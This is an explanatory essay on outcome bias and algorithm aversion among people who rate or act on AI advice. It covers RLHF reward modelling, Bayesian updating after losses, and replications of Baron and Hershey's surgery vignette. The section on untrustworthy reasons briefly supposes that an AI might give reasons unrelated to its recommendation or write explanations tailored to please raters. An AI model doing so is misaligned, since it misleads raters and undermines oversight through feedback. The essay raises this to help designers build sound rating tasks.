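# Outcome bias and algorithm aversion in the people who rate and use AI advice

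## Decisions, results and the people who rate AI advice

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the result gives no information about the quality of the decision. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human's judgement to a more accurate algorithm's, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Both matter for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that give advice, because the people who judge the advice often already know how it turned out. Developers use people's ratings to train and compare models, and people who receive advice at work decide from experience whether to keep following it. If luck sways either judgement, a system that gives good advice can get lower ratings or lose users after a bad result.

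Psychologists have mostly studied outcome bias and algorithm aversion separately. In early studies of outcome bias, people judged doctors, patients and gamblers. Research on algorithm aversion grew out of long-running comparisons between human forecasters and statistical formulas. Few studies combine the two. In one of them, *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025), a person rewards or penalises another who may have left a risky investment to an algorithm. Even fewer experiments test AI advice whose reasons everyone could read and which then led to a loss by chance alone. Much of the evidence therefore comes from related cases, and how far it applies to AI advice is often a matter of judgement.

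### A choice between two gambles

An AI advises a client who wants the highest average gain and must choose between two options. Each option pays nothing if it fails.

| Option | Payment | Chance of payment | Chance of nothing | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 points | 80% | 20% | 40 points |
| B | 150 points | 40% | 60% | 60 points |

The average gain is the payment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Over a hundred such choices, a client who always took B would collect about 6,000 points, compared with about 4,000 from A, but would get nothing about sixty times. B is the right recommendation, even though it is more likely to fail than succeed on any one occasion.

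Suppose the adviser recommends B and shows the client the payments, the odds and the multiplication. The odds and the arithmetic are correct, but the client takes B and gets nothing. Real advisers usually have to estimate the odds, and a client may reasonably doubt their estimates. The example assumes the odds are known so that bad luck is the only explanation for the result.

It also sets the goal, and a different goal would change the answer. A client who needs 50 points by evening to pay a debt should take A, and recommending B would be bad advice even if B then paid 150.

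### What the terms mean

*Decision quality* is how good a choice was given what the chooser could know at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards for the standard view that a decision is a bet whose merit "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". In the example, the stakes are 50 and 150 points and the odds are 80% and 40%. The outcome doesn't change those numbers, so the recommendation of B is just as good when B fails as when it succeeds.

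*Outcome bias* means letting the result change one's rating of a decision when the result adds nothing relevant to what one already knew. For example, two people read the same message from the adviser, and the one who then learns that B paid nothing rates the advice lower than the one who learns that it paid 150. People often have good reason to look at results, though. If the adviser had written only "take B", with no odds, a loss would be some hint that the odds were poor. To show a bias and not a sensible inference, an experiment has to give the judge everything that the decision maker knew, and Baron and Hershey designed theirs to do this.

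Baron and Hershey suggest that people judge decisions by their results because this is a useful habit when there is little else to go on, and that they carry it over to cases where they have the full facts. A loss also draws attention to the arguments against the choice. The adviser's message included the 60% chance of getting nothing, but that chance seems much larger after someone gets nothing. Baron and Hershey also mention that people may treat luck as a personal trait, as though some decision makers should have sensed what was coming.

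Unlike outcome bias, which is a mistake about merit, *hindsight bias* is a mistake about probability. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) defines it as believing, after learning of an event, that it was more predictable than it was beforehand. The paper distinguishes three layers: misremembering an earlier estimate ("I said it would fail"), seeing the event as inevitable ("it had to fail"), and claiming personal foresight ("I knew it would fail").

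Hindsight bias can produce a low rating by itself. Suppose the client, after the loss, recalls B's chance of paying as 20% instead of 40%. At 20%, B would be worth 30 points on average, less than A's 40, so recommending it would look like a mistake. B looks worse than A whenever the remembered chance is below about 27%, since 27% of 150 is roughly 40. Another client might remember the 40% correctly, agree that B had the better average, and still mark the advice down because it lost. Baron and Hershey set out to find this direct effect of the result on the rating. Printing the odds beside the result ought to correct the first client's memory, but it would do little to change the second client's rating.

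Hindsight bias is easy to confuse with learning from experience. Roese and Vohs distinguish the two by how the knowledge is used. People can rightly use a known result to decide what to do next, but it misleads them when they judge how skilfully someone chose before the result was known.

*Algorithm aversion* concerns a choice between sources of advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, illustrate it with a drive to work. A driver who leaves the usual route on a hunch and arrives twenty minutes late will probably shrug it off, but many drivers would hesitate to use a satellite navigation device again if it had made the same misjudgement. Such a reaction counts as algorithm aversion only if the algorithm is better than the human whom people prefer to it. In the example of the AI adviser, a client who dismisses it after a loss and turns to a human who always picks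 A gives up 20 points per choice on average. The client loses no points by switching if the human would also have picked B, and switching is wise if the human knows the odds better than the AI does.

Writers use the term "algorithm aversion" more loosely than this. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, note that some apply it where nobody knows whether the algorithm or the human does better, and some even where the human does better, in which case the aversion doesn't seem to be a mistake. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, use it to mean judging an algorithm's error more harshly than the same error by a person. Sunstein and Gaffe call that "asymmetrical forgiveness" and treat it as one of several causes of algorithm aversion, along with the wish to stay in control and the belief that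 certain experts know things no algorithm could. It is safer to keep the term for the preference for people over algorithms and describe the harsher judgement in plain words, since a person can have either without the other. The opposite preference, for algorithms over people, is called algorithm appreciation.

A client can also show outcome bias without algorithm aversion, by marking down a human adviser who recommended B as much as they mark down the machine. A client who says "the advice was sound, but from now on I want a person" may be averse to algorithms but still judge the decision fairly.

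### Faults and bad luck

An algorithm's "error" can be a fault in its advice or a bad result from good advice. The adviser might swap the two probabilities, multiply incorrectly or overlook what the client wants, and a better system would have avoided those faults. Or it might recommend B for the right reasons, and B might then pay nothing. An adviser with the same information could have prevented that loss only by recommending A, which is worse advice.

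In research on outcome bias, participants judge a decision after learning its odds of success and its result. The decision and the odds are the same in both versions of the story, and the results differ only by luck, so a bad result is not evidence of a fault in the decision. Rating the unlucky version lower is then a mistake, whether or not a better adviser was available.

Research on algorithm aversion mostly works with forecasts, where an error is the gap between the forecast and what happened. When a statistical model predicts how well a student will do, the gap mixes flaws in the model with events that no application form could have revealed. People who see the gap cannot tell how much of it came from each. The test is whether the algorithm misses by less, on average, than the human. Dietvorst and colleagues treat some error as almost inevitable for any forecaster, so in their view abandoning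 the better one is a mistake even if part of its error was avoidable.

A finding that people drop an algorithm after it errs therefore does not establish that they would drop an adviser that had shown them the odds and lost a good bet. They may have taken the error, perhaps rightly, for a fault in the algorithm. Two lines of work help fill this gap. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, consider the best possible algorithm in an inherently unpredictable domain, where the remaining error is chance. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman study "blatant" mistakes, those that even people with little expertise confidently recognise as mistakes. B's loss was due to chance, but it may look like a blatant mistake to somebody who sees only the zero.

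### Raters and operators

A *rater* is a person whose scores or comparisons of AI advice help to evaluate or train a model. Many raters are paid workers whom developers hire directly or through specialist firms, and others are ordinary users. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual ways to collect ratings: the rater chooses between two answers to the same question, scores a single answer from one to five, or presses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Judging two pieces of advice together is called *side-by-side rating*. A bias that appears when people judge one piece at a time may differ in strength when they compare two.

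An *operator* is a person who receives AI advice at work and decides whether to follow it, such as a buyer for a chain of shops who gets a weekly recommendation from the system. If every recommendation resembled option B, more than a third of such buyers would see the first two fail (0.6 × 0.6 = 36%). When they decided whether to follow the third, their only other information would be the system's reasons.

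A rater's judgement goes into a training signal or a score, which may affect the advice other people later receive. An operator's judgement affects whether they follow the system's next recommendation, override it or stop asking for advice. One person can make both judgements, as when the buyer presses thumbs-down on last week's advice and ignores this week's.

An operator who follows advice more often does not necessarily make better decisions. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, concludes that people neither distrust nor defer to algorithms across the board. The survey's standard is calibrated reliance, which means using the system where it improves decisions and holding back where it is unreliable. An operator can fall short of this standard by rejecting useful advice despite good evidence of its performance, or by *over-reliance*, which means following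 wrong advice when the operator could have known better. Irlenbusch adds that some refusals that look like aversion are reasonable, such as when an expert will be blamed for the errors of a system they don't fully control. The buyer whose manager counts failures and never looks at averages has a reason to prefer A that has nothing to do with algorithms.

### How ratings train a model

Developers call the standard method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Stripped of its engineering, it runs as follows.

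1. The developer takes a language model that has learned to continue text and trains it on good sample answers, until it answers questions reliably.
2. The model writes two or more answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. Comparing answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.
3. The developer fits a *reward model* to many such choices. This is usually a second language model, altered so that it puts out a single number for each answer: a prediction of how well raters would like it.
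4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

The third step usually rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, set out in full. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

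P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

When two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will choose each one half the time. If the first answer scores one point higher, the model predicts that they will choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding ten to every score would not change the predictions.

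The fourth step uses the reward model instead of raters. In its standard form, the model's only inputs are the question and the answer, which don't include whether B paid. If raters marked an answer down because of a loss, the fitting procedure can only link the low mark to something in the text, such as the recommendation of B.

Some newer methods have no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, the best known, adjusts the language model directly from the raters' choices, so whatever influenced those choices still affects the model. Developers now supplement RLHF by training models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and by having AI systems do part of the rating. According to Lambert, leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and the exact mix of human and AI ratings behind the latest models is not public.

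Raters usually judge an answer as soon as it appears, before anyone has acted on it. *RLHS* (2025) criticises RLHF for depending on this immediate feedback and proposes *simulated hindsight*, in which raters see a model's prediction of what would follow from the advice before they rate it. Outcome bias cannot affect a rating made before the result is known. It can affect ratings made afterwards, for example when a user acts on the advice, gets a bad result, and goes back to press thumbs-down.

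## When a bad result should count against the advice

Anyone who sets up ratings of AI advice must first decide whether raters should consider the result at all, and that depends on what else the raters know.

### Who knew what

Baron and Hershey sort the information about a decision by who has it. Only the decision maker has *actor information*, and only the person judging the decision has *judge information*, which usually includes the result. Both have *joint information*. When the adviser recommends option B and states the payments and odds, those figures are joint information, and the news that B paid nothing is judge information. If the adviser writes only "take B", the odds are actor information and the client has to guess them.

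A result cannot change how good a decision was, but Baron and Hershey point out that it can properly change a judge's beliefs about what the decision maker knew. Someone who knows only that a space shuttle has crashed, for example, may reasonably begin by suspecting a bad decision. For the same reason, a loss counts against a bare "take B" but not against the same advice with verified odds. A loss is evidence only about the probabilities, not about what the decision maker was trying to achieve, so a client who wonders whether the adviser allowed for a debt due that evening has to look for the answer in the message.

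Results can also be evidence about the next choice. Drawing a red card from a deck of unknown make-up is a reason to think the deck holds more red cards, but drawing one from an ordinary deck, then replacing it and reshuffling, gives no information about the next draw. Baron and Hershey built an experiment on this difference. Students imagined a classmate choosing between an ordinary deck and a "mystery" deck, with a red card winning $20 for each of them. In one version the classmate tried the mystery deck, lost, and switched to the ordinary one, which was sensible because the black card was a bad sign about the mystery deck. In another version the classmate ignored a good sign by switching after winning with the mystery deck.

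So the classmate who lost had decided better. Yet the results, which were evidence about the deck, mostly moved students' opinions of the classmate in the wrong direction. After the losses, 12 students became less willing to let the classmate choose for them and 3 became more willing. After the wins, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing.

People also react to results that carry no information. In a laboratory game in *Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019), one player spent money to improve another's chance of a prize, and a random draw then decided who won. The second player saw exactly how much the first had spent, so the result added no information about the first player's effort. Players still punished bad luck as heavily as a drop in effort of 1.4 standard deviations. Outsiders who saw the effort and luck from a single round also guessed that unlucky players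 made less effort in general.

### How much one failure is worth

Suppose a client sees only whether an adviser's recommendations succeed. A good adviser's recommendations succeed 70% of the time and a poor adviser's 50%, and the client initially thinks this adviser is equally likely to be good or poor. If 100 good advisers and 100 poor ones each made one recommendation, 30 of the good advisers' recommendations and 50 of the poor advisers' would fail. Good advisers account for 30 of those 80 failures, so after one failure the chance that this adviser is good falls from 50% to 37.5%.

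Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability with new evidence, extends this to a longer record. If the results are independent, each success multiplies the odds of "good" against "poor" by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each failure multiplies them by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Starting from even odds, six successes and four failures give odds of 1.4⁶ × 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.98, which is still almost even.

| Record | Chance that the adviser is good |
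|---|---|
| One failure | 37.5% |
| 5 successes in 10 | 29% |
| 6 successes in 10 | 49% |
| 7 successes in 10 | 69% |
| 8 successes in 10 | 84% |

Ten results are a weak basis for judging an adviser, since one more success can raise the probability that the adviser is good from 49% to 69%. A good adviser has six or fewer successes in ten about 35% of the time, and a poor one has seven or more about 17% of the time. With fifty results, a client who rated advisers as good if they had at least 31 successes would misjudge about 8% of good advisers and 6% of poor ones. Clients do not reliably draw the right inference from results even when they have the figures they need.

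The calculation changes when the client can check the adviser's reasoning. If 90% of good advisers' explanations pass a careful check, compared with 30% of poor advisers', a pass raises the chance that the adviser is good from 50% to 75% before the result is known. The effect of a later failure depends on how much the check covered. If the client has verified the payments, the odds and the multiplication, B fails 60% of the time whoever recommends it, so a failure leaves the figure at 75%. If the client could check only the multiplication, and good advisers still succeed more often (70% against 50%) because they estimate the odds better, a failure lowers the figure from 75% to 64%.

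Enough bad results can cast doubt even on well-established odds. Tomasik (2013), in *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?*, gives the example of a coin whose flips do more good than harm on average. Someone should keep flipping it whatever the last flip did, but should start to question the coin after enough bad flips. If B failed ten times running, which has a chance of about 0.6% at the stated odds, the client should check those odds again. Tomasik is writing about moral praise and blame, but his advice also applies here. People should rely on results when there are many trials and failures do little harm, and on expected value when the odds are well known or there will be only a few trials.

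Raters can also react too little to a result. Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, compared people's judgements of auditors with what Bayes' rule implied from each person's own prior beliefs. After a bad result, people raised their estimate of negligence too much when the correct probability was fairly low, and too little when it was fairly high. Grenier, Peecher and Piercey (2007), in *Judging Auditor Negligence*, put the change from over-reaction to under-reaction at about 40%. They also found that most earlier remedies made the under-reaction worse, because they worked by making people rely less on results. These studies concern human auditors, and they use "outcome bias" for any over-reaction, including to a result that is partly informative. They still give a designer a reason not to tell every rater to ignore results. In the example, a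 client who stays at 50% after a failure is as mistaken as one who drops to 25%.

Researchers have disputed whether judging by results is an error. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticised earlier research for failing to establish that it was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rested on a probabilistic form of "affirming the consequent", and that researchers can study judging by results without deciding whether it is biased. Affirming the consequent is the fallacy of reasoning that because rain wets the street, a wet street means it must have rained. The probabilistic version would be to reason that because poor advice often fails, advice that failed was probably poor.

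Bayes' rule supports a weaker conclusion. A client who began 80% confident that the adviser was good should be about 71% confident after one failure. The failure counts against the adviser, but the adviser is still much more likely to be good than not. Unlike a researcher, a designer can't leave the question of bias open, because the answer determines whether the rating should include the result.

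### Whether an algorithm's errors deserve a stronger reaction

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. That may be partly reasonable. In WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo suggests that people who think algorithms follow simple, fixed rules could take an error as a sign that the rule is bad. A human's error, she suggests, has more possible explanations and leaves room for improvement. Dietvorst's participants did tend to expect humans to be better at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions.

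The argument is strong once someone has found a fault. A program that swaps two probabilities may do so for every client, whereas a tired human may do it once. But unless the mistake is obvious, the client sees only a loss and has to work out whether a fault caused it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the adviser has a fault that makes it fail in every case of a certain kind, and that otherwise it fails in 30% of such cases. One failure raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 27%. A second failure in the same kind of case raises it to 55%, and a third to 80%. A single success in such a case rules out this fault. The first failure is therefore a good reason to look for a pattern, but bad luck is still the more likely explanation. Looking for a pattern is also easier with an AI than with a person, because a developer can test it on many similar cases with known answers instead of waiting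 for new results. If the client has already verified the reasons and the odds behind a recommendation, a loss can't reveal a hidden fault in that recommendation.

An algorithm's average record already includes its systematic errors. Dietvorst's participants avoided the algorithm even when they had seen it outperform the human despite any such errors. Repeated errors are a greater concern if future cases will differ from past ones, or if one fault could hurt many clients at the same time.

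An experiment by Tariq and colleagues suggests that fixed rules don't fully explain the harsher judgement. Participants read about either an admissions officer or a program that failed to identify 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. On a six-point scale of severity and concern, they rated the program's errors 0.78 points worse than the officer's when officers were the established method, but only 0.31 points worse when programs were, even though the program's rules were just as fixed. However, most of the change came from harsher ratings of the officer, and the established method had been in use for ten years, which participants could reasonably have taken as a sign of reliability.

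Most direct evidence on how often AI errors repeat comes from several models answering the same questions, rather than from one model repeating a mistake across cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The questions had correct answers, so luck in how events turned out did not affect the results.

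Forecasting errors are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 questions about real events. Each error is the forecast probability minus the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who correctly gave every event a 40% chance would have perfectly correlated errors without either being at fault, so the 0.77 reflects both shared faults and shared luck. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline for independence and on which models and questions one compares.

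The source of the correlation matters less when counting losses. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten forecasting agents running on the same language model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Similarly, if ten clients follow one recommendation about one event and all lose, a designer has little more than one result, however many of the clients give a thumbs-down.

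People can also rationally reject an algorithm for reasons unrelated to what its errors reveal. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which a worker overrides an algorithm to look skilled, because skilled workers have reason to disagree with it more often. The worker does this even when the algorithm's information is better, and more often when the algorithm is less certain. An override is therefore weak evidence that the advice was bad, even if the worker acted rationally.

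### When raters cannot trust the reasons

We have assumed so far that the adviser's stated reasons are honest. Baron and Hershey accept that judging by results is especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. Tomasik also warns that people judged by their reasoning may adjust their beliefs to support the conclusion they wanted. An AI system might likewise give reasons that played no part in its recommendation, or learn to write explanations that raters like.

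How much a bad result should count against the advice depends on whether the rater can check the adviser's reasons independently. If the odds come from a published lottery table, B is a sound recommendation whatever the adviser's motives. If the 40% comes only from the adviser, the real chance might be 20%, which would make A the better choice. A single failure is weak evidence of the lower chance, since it is only 1.3 times as likely at 20% as at 40%. A series of results can expose a dishonest adviser, because exactly one success in ten attempts is nearly seven times as likely at 20% as at 40%.

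Raters should not distrust the reasons given for advice merely because the result was bad. Baron and Hershey suggest that their participants may have disbelieved what they read about the decision maker's information, and they count this as a bias too unless the participants had a good reason. A designer can give raters such a reason, or remove it, by checking a sample of the adviser's stated odds against outside data. A second AI model is a weaker check. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because they marked wrong answers as right when they made the same mistakes themselves.

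Advisers can also manipulate results. Brownback and Kuhn let the players who had spent the money decide whether to reveal their luck before the punishment. These players were nearly twice as likely to reveal good luck as bad, and 64% were willing to pay to do so. A record of results helps protect against deception only if someone other than the adviser chooses which cases go into it.

### A test for a given rating task

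A designer can put these questions to any rating task, in this order.

1. **Can the rater check everything the adviser knew that matters to the choice?** If so, keep the result out of the rating. This is the case of option B with verified odds.
2. **If something remains hidden, would poor advice have failed more often than good advice here?** If not, the result is still no evidence. If so, it should move the rating, but only as far as that difference justifies.
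3. **How many independent results are there, and who selected them?** Collect all the cases or a random sample, and count losses from the same event once.
4. **Do the losses have something in common?** Test the system on similar cases. If it keeps failing more often than the odds predict, look for the fault and mark down the advice that contains it.

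## Measuring how far results sway ratings

When raters can check everything an adviser knew, the result should not affect their rating. Psychologists have a standard experiment for measuring how much it does anyway, and a designer can run it on people who rate AI advice. For the adviser that recommends option B, the experiment has four steps.

1. Write one message that recommends B and gives the payments, the odds and the reasoning. Every rater reads the same message.
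2. Tell a random half of the raters that B paid 150 points, and tell the other half that it paid nothing.
3. Ask how good the recommendation was, given what the adviser could know when making it.
4. Subtract the average rating after the loss from the average rating after the win.

Raters are randomly assigned an ending to read, so the two groups should otherwise be much alike. If they rate fairly, the groups' ratings should be nearly the same, and a difference too large to be chance is outcome bias. A log of real advice can't replace random assignment, because the recommendations that failed may have been worse to begin with.

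Without the odds in the message, the difference would mix sensible inference with bias. Stating them once may not be enough, because people forget them. Vives, Aparici and Costa (2018), in *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making*, asked 159 people to imagine investing €5,000 with one of two brokers, whose chances of success were 43% and 54%. Twenty minutes later, they learned whether they had gained or lost €750. They rated their own choice on a scale from 1 to 7, averaging about 6.3 after a gain. After a loss, the average was 4.9 for those who did the task in Spanish, their native language, and 3.9 for those who did it in English. But when they tried to recall the two percentages, their combined error averaged between 12 and 16 points. Some of the lower ratings could therefore come from misremembered odds, so it is safer to keep the odds on the screen beside the result.

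People who rate both endings remember their first score and repeat it to be consistent, which hides part of the effect. They might also infer that the ending is supposed to matter, since it is the only difference between the two stories. Vives and colleagues tried both designs with a story about a heart operation. The gap between success and failure was 0.37 to 0.48 points on a seven-point scale when students rated both endings, and 0.42 to 0.54 when each student rated only one. The difference between the designs was small in that case, but it may be larger in other studies. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a remedy in which people rate ten decisions and then rate them again a week later with different results, but giving each rater only one ending is simpler.

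### Baron and Hershey's experiments

The heart operation comes from Baron and Hershey. A 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. After a trial run, the researchers chose 8% so that the decision would seem difficult.

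In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical cases on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable). Zero meant that the decision and its opposite were equally good. On average, the students rated the physician's decision 0.85, or mildly correct, when the operation succeeded and −0.05, or no better than its opposite, when the patient died.

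Across the seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, ratings were 0.70 points higher after success. The students saw both versions of each case, spaced as far apart as possible, and many said they had repeated their earlier answer. They gave both versions the same rating in 46% of comparisons, favoured the success in 44% and favoured the failure in 9%. In one pair, about a physician who ordered a worthless test, the result made almost no difference (1.15 after a cure and 1.20 without one).

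The gap was larger when a physician made the decision (0.80) than when the patient did (0.48), but it appeared in both cases. Part of the gap for physicians might have arisen because students suspected that the physician knew more than the story included, or blamed the death on clumsy surgery.

Baron and Hershey dealt with the objection more directly by using gambles. They told 40 participants to imagine that a fair roulette wheel would settle each one, so participants had no reason to suppose that the person choosing had private information or that greater skill would have helped. In one case, a man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice of the gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The average gap over four such pairs of cases was 9.9 points.

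In the same experiment, ratings also depended on what the option not taken would have paid. When the man took the certain $200, participants rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing, but 9.3 if it would have paid $300. In a test of AI advice, raters who learn that B failed should therefore all be told the same thing about how A would have turned out, or all be told nothing about it.

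In another experiment, participants read that hospital staff would carry out each procedure and that the physician who made the decision had no say over which staff. They then predicted the physician's competence as a decision maker on a scale from 0 to 100, imagining that patients would use the prediction to choose a doctor. Predictions were 3.4 points higher after success, and ratings of the decision were 2.9 points higher on the 60-point scale. Participants whose predictions were more influenced by the result also tended to let it influence their ratings of the decision more (the two effects had a correlation of 0.85). If raters of AI advice do the same, a lucky answer could improve their opinion of the model as well as of the answer.

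These gaps are about 3% and 5% of their scales, compared with 12% in the first experiment and 17% for the gambles. They may be smaller partly because the researchers left out the ratings of anyone who thought results ought to count.

Baron and Hershey also tested their suggestion that a result draws attention to the arguments on one side. They asked 41 people to rate decisions and the importance of the arguments for and against them. When a physician had chosen surgery, participants rated the arguments for operating as more important after a success than after a death. Baron and Hershey found no such shift when the patient had chosen, or in cases about diagnostic tests. The result still swayed ratings of the decision in all three groups of cases, so attention can be only part of the explanation.

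### The same operation, thirty years later

Twenty students are too few to estimate the size of an effect precisely. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people and published their analysis plan before collecting the data. Each person read only one version. Before rating the decision, they had to answer four questions correctly, including one about the percentage of patients who die from the operation.

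Comparing studies that use different scales requires a common unit, usually Cohen's *d*. This is the gap between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of ratings within each group. In the replication, the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after success and 0.45 after death. That gap of 1.36 points, divided by a spread of about 1.25, gives a *d* of roughly 1.1. If ratings follow a bell curve and someone picks one rater at random from each group, the rater who read about the success gives the higher score about 78% of the time at a *d* of 1.1, compared with 64% at 0.5 and 50% at zero.

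When the patient made the decision, *d* was 0.77. Raters also disagreed more after a death. For the physician's decision, the standard deviation was 1.55 after death and 0.84 after success, so some raters seem to have marked the decision down heavily and others hardly at all.

Neither the original experiment nor the replication had a group that rated the decision without learning the result, so neither can show whether success raised the ratings, death lowered them, or both.

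A third large study, *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), used the same story with one number changed and surveyed 2,058 people in the United States. Those who read that the operation succeeded rated the physician's decision 1.66 on average, while those who read that the man died rated it 0.88. The successful operation had a stated death risk of 8%, and the failed one had a stated risk of only 2%. Fair raters would have given the higher score to the physician whose patient died, because that decision carried less risk.

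The mismatch in risk makes the finding stronger evidence that a bias exists, but a worse measure of its size. The failed operation's lower risk probably raised its ratings and hid part of the effect. No group read about an 8% risk and a death, so the data can't show how much of the effect was hidden.

About four weeks later, each person rated the same version again. The averages were 1.64 and 1.04, so the gap had shrunk from 0.78 to 0.60 points. Because nobody switched versions, the retest shows that the difference between the groups lasted, but it is not a second independent experiment.

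The table compares the studies of the physician's decision. The values of *d* for Vives and colleagues are calculated from their published averages and standard deviations. The value for Toubia and colleagues is calculated from their test statistic, assuming the two groups were about equal in size.

| Study | Raters | Scale | After success | After death | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | 20, who saw both endings | −3 to 3 | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.53 |
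| Vives and colleagues, in Spanish | 346 | 1 to 7 | 5.54 | 5.12 | 0.38 |
| Vives and colleagues, in English | 338 | 1 to 7 | 5.44 | 4.90 | 0.47 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | 345 | −3 to 3 | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Toubia and colleagues, first survey | 2,058 | −3 to 3 | 1.66 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

The effect is in the same direction in every study, but the largest is almost three times the smallest. The studies differ in their participants, the wording of their scales and their procedures, and it is hard to know which difference matters. One possible explanation is the questions that Aiyer and colleagues asked before the rating. These questions made sure that people knew the odds, but one was whether the operation had succeeded, which may have drawn people's attention to the result.

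Some published values of *d* are not comparable with those in the table. When each person rates both good and bad results, researchers often divide the average gap between the ratings by how much that gap varies from person to person, which can give a much larger or smaller number. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* reports a *d* of this kind, 0.73 from 409 people, and *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* reports another, 1.69 from 46 people who judged four parenting dilemmas. In the parenting study, the size of the effect also varied across the dilemmas, so testing raters on a single decision could be misleading.

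Toubia and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 mini each participant's answers to other questions and asked it to respond as that person would. The simulated participants all approved of the physician's decision, with no significant difference between success and death. A designer who tested a rating task only on such simulated raters would have wrongly concluded that the result did not affect ratings.

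### What raters think they ought to do

If people in these studies believe that a bad result makes a decision bad, they are answering a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask. Baron and Hershey checked for this belief by asking the last eight students in their first experiment whether they should take the result into account. Seven said they should not, and one was unsure. The seven still rated decisions higher after success. Four of the eight also believed they had ignored the result, but their ratings were between 0.29 and 1.43 points higher when things went well.

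Some participants in the later experiment on competence defended using the result. One seemed to treat luck as a skill, writing that a good result "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

The replication found very different beliefs about whether outcomes should count. Aiyer and colleagues asked everyone whether they should take the outcome into account, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), and the four groups averaged between 4.1 and 4.5. Only 44 of the 705 people who finished the survey chose 1 or 2. Those 44 still rated the decision higher after success, with a *d* of 0.64, though with so few people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.1.

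The question about whether outcomes should count came after the rating, so people may have been justifying the rating they had just given. People who had read about a success were also somewhat more likely to say that outcomes should count. Some may have taken "the outcome" to mean the possible outcomes, including the 8% risk of death, which raters should consider. Even so, raters may not share the decision theorist's view of what makes a decision good. The large effects in the replication probably come partly from a bias that people would disown and partly from a belief, which many of them hold, that outcomes should count.

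Raters' written reasons do not reliably show whether the result influenced them. In the experiment with two decks of cards, Baron and Hershey asked students to explain their opinion of the classmate who had chosen the decks. Many wrote that everything was luck and that they could not judge. Among the students whose willingness to let the classmate choose had followed the result, only one gave the result as a reason.

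### Professional judges

Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, tested 62 doctors who supervise trainee general practitioners in the Netherlands and assess their decisions. The supervisors averaged almost 20 years' experience as doctors and 8 as supervisors. Each read six cases in which a trainee settled on one of two plausible diagnoses without testing for the other. In one case, the trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia and never considers a blood clot in the lung. The patient either recovers or turns out to have the clot.

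Each supervisor saw three cases with good endings and three with bad ones, and never saw both endings of the same case. They gave the trainees an average of 6.26 out of 10 after a good ending and 5.25 after a bad one. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so a bad ending lowered the average from a pass to a fail.

The supervisors then wrote feedback and scored the trainee again, but the extra reflection did not change the scores. The feedback showed little outcome bias, since about 97% of the supervisors' points concerned the trainee's reasoning rather than the result, although they made more criticisms after a bad result.

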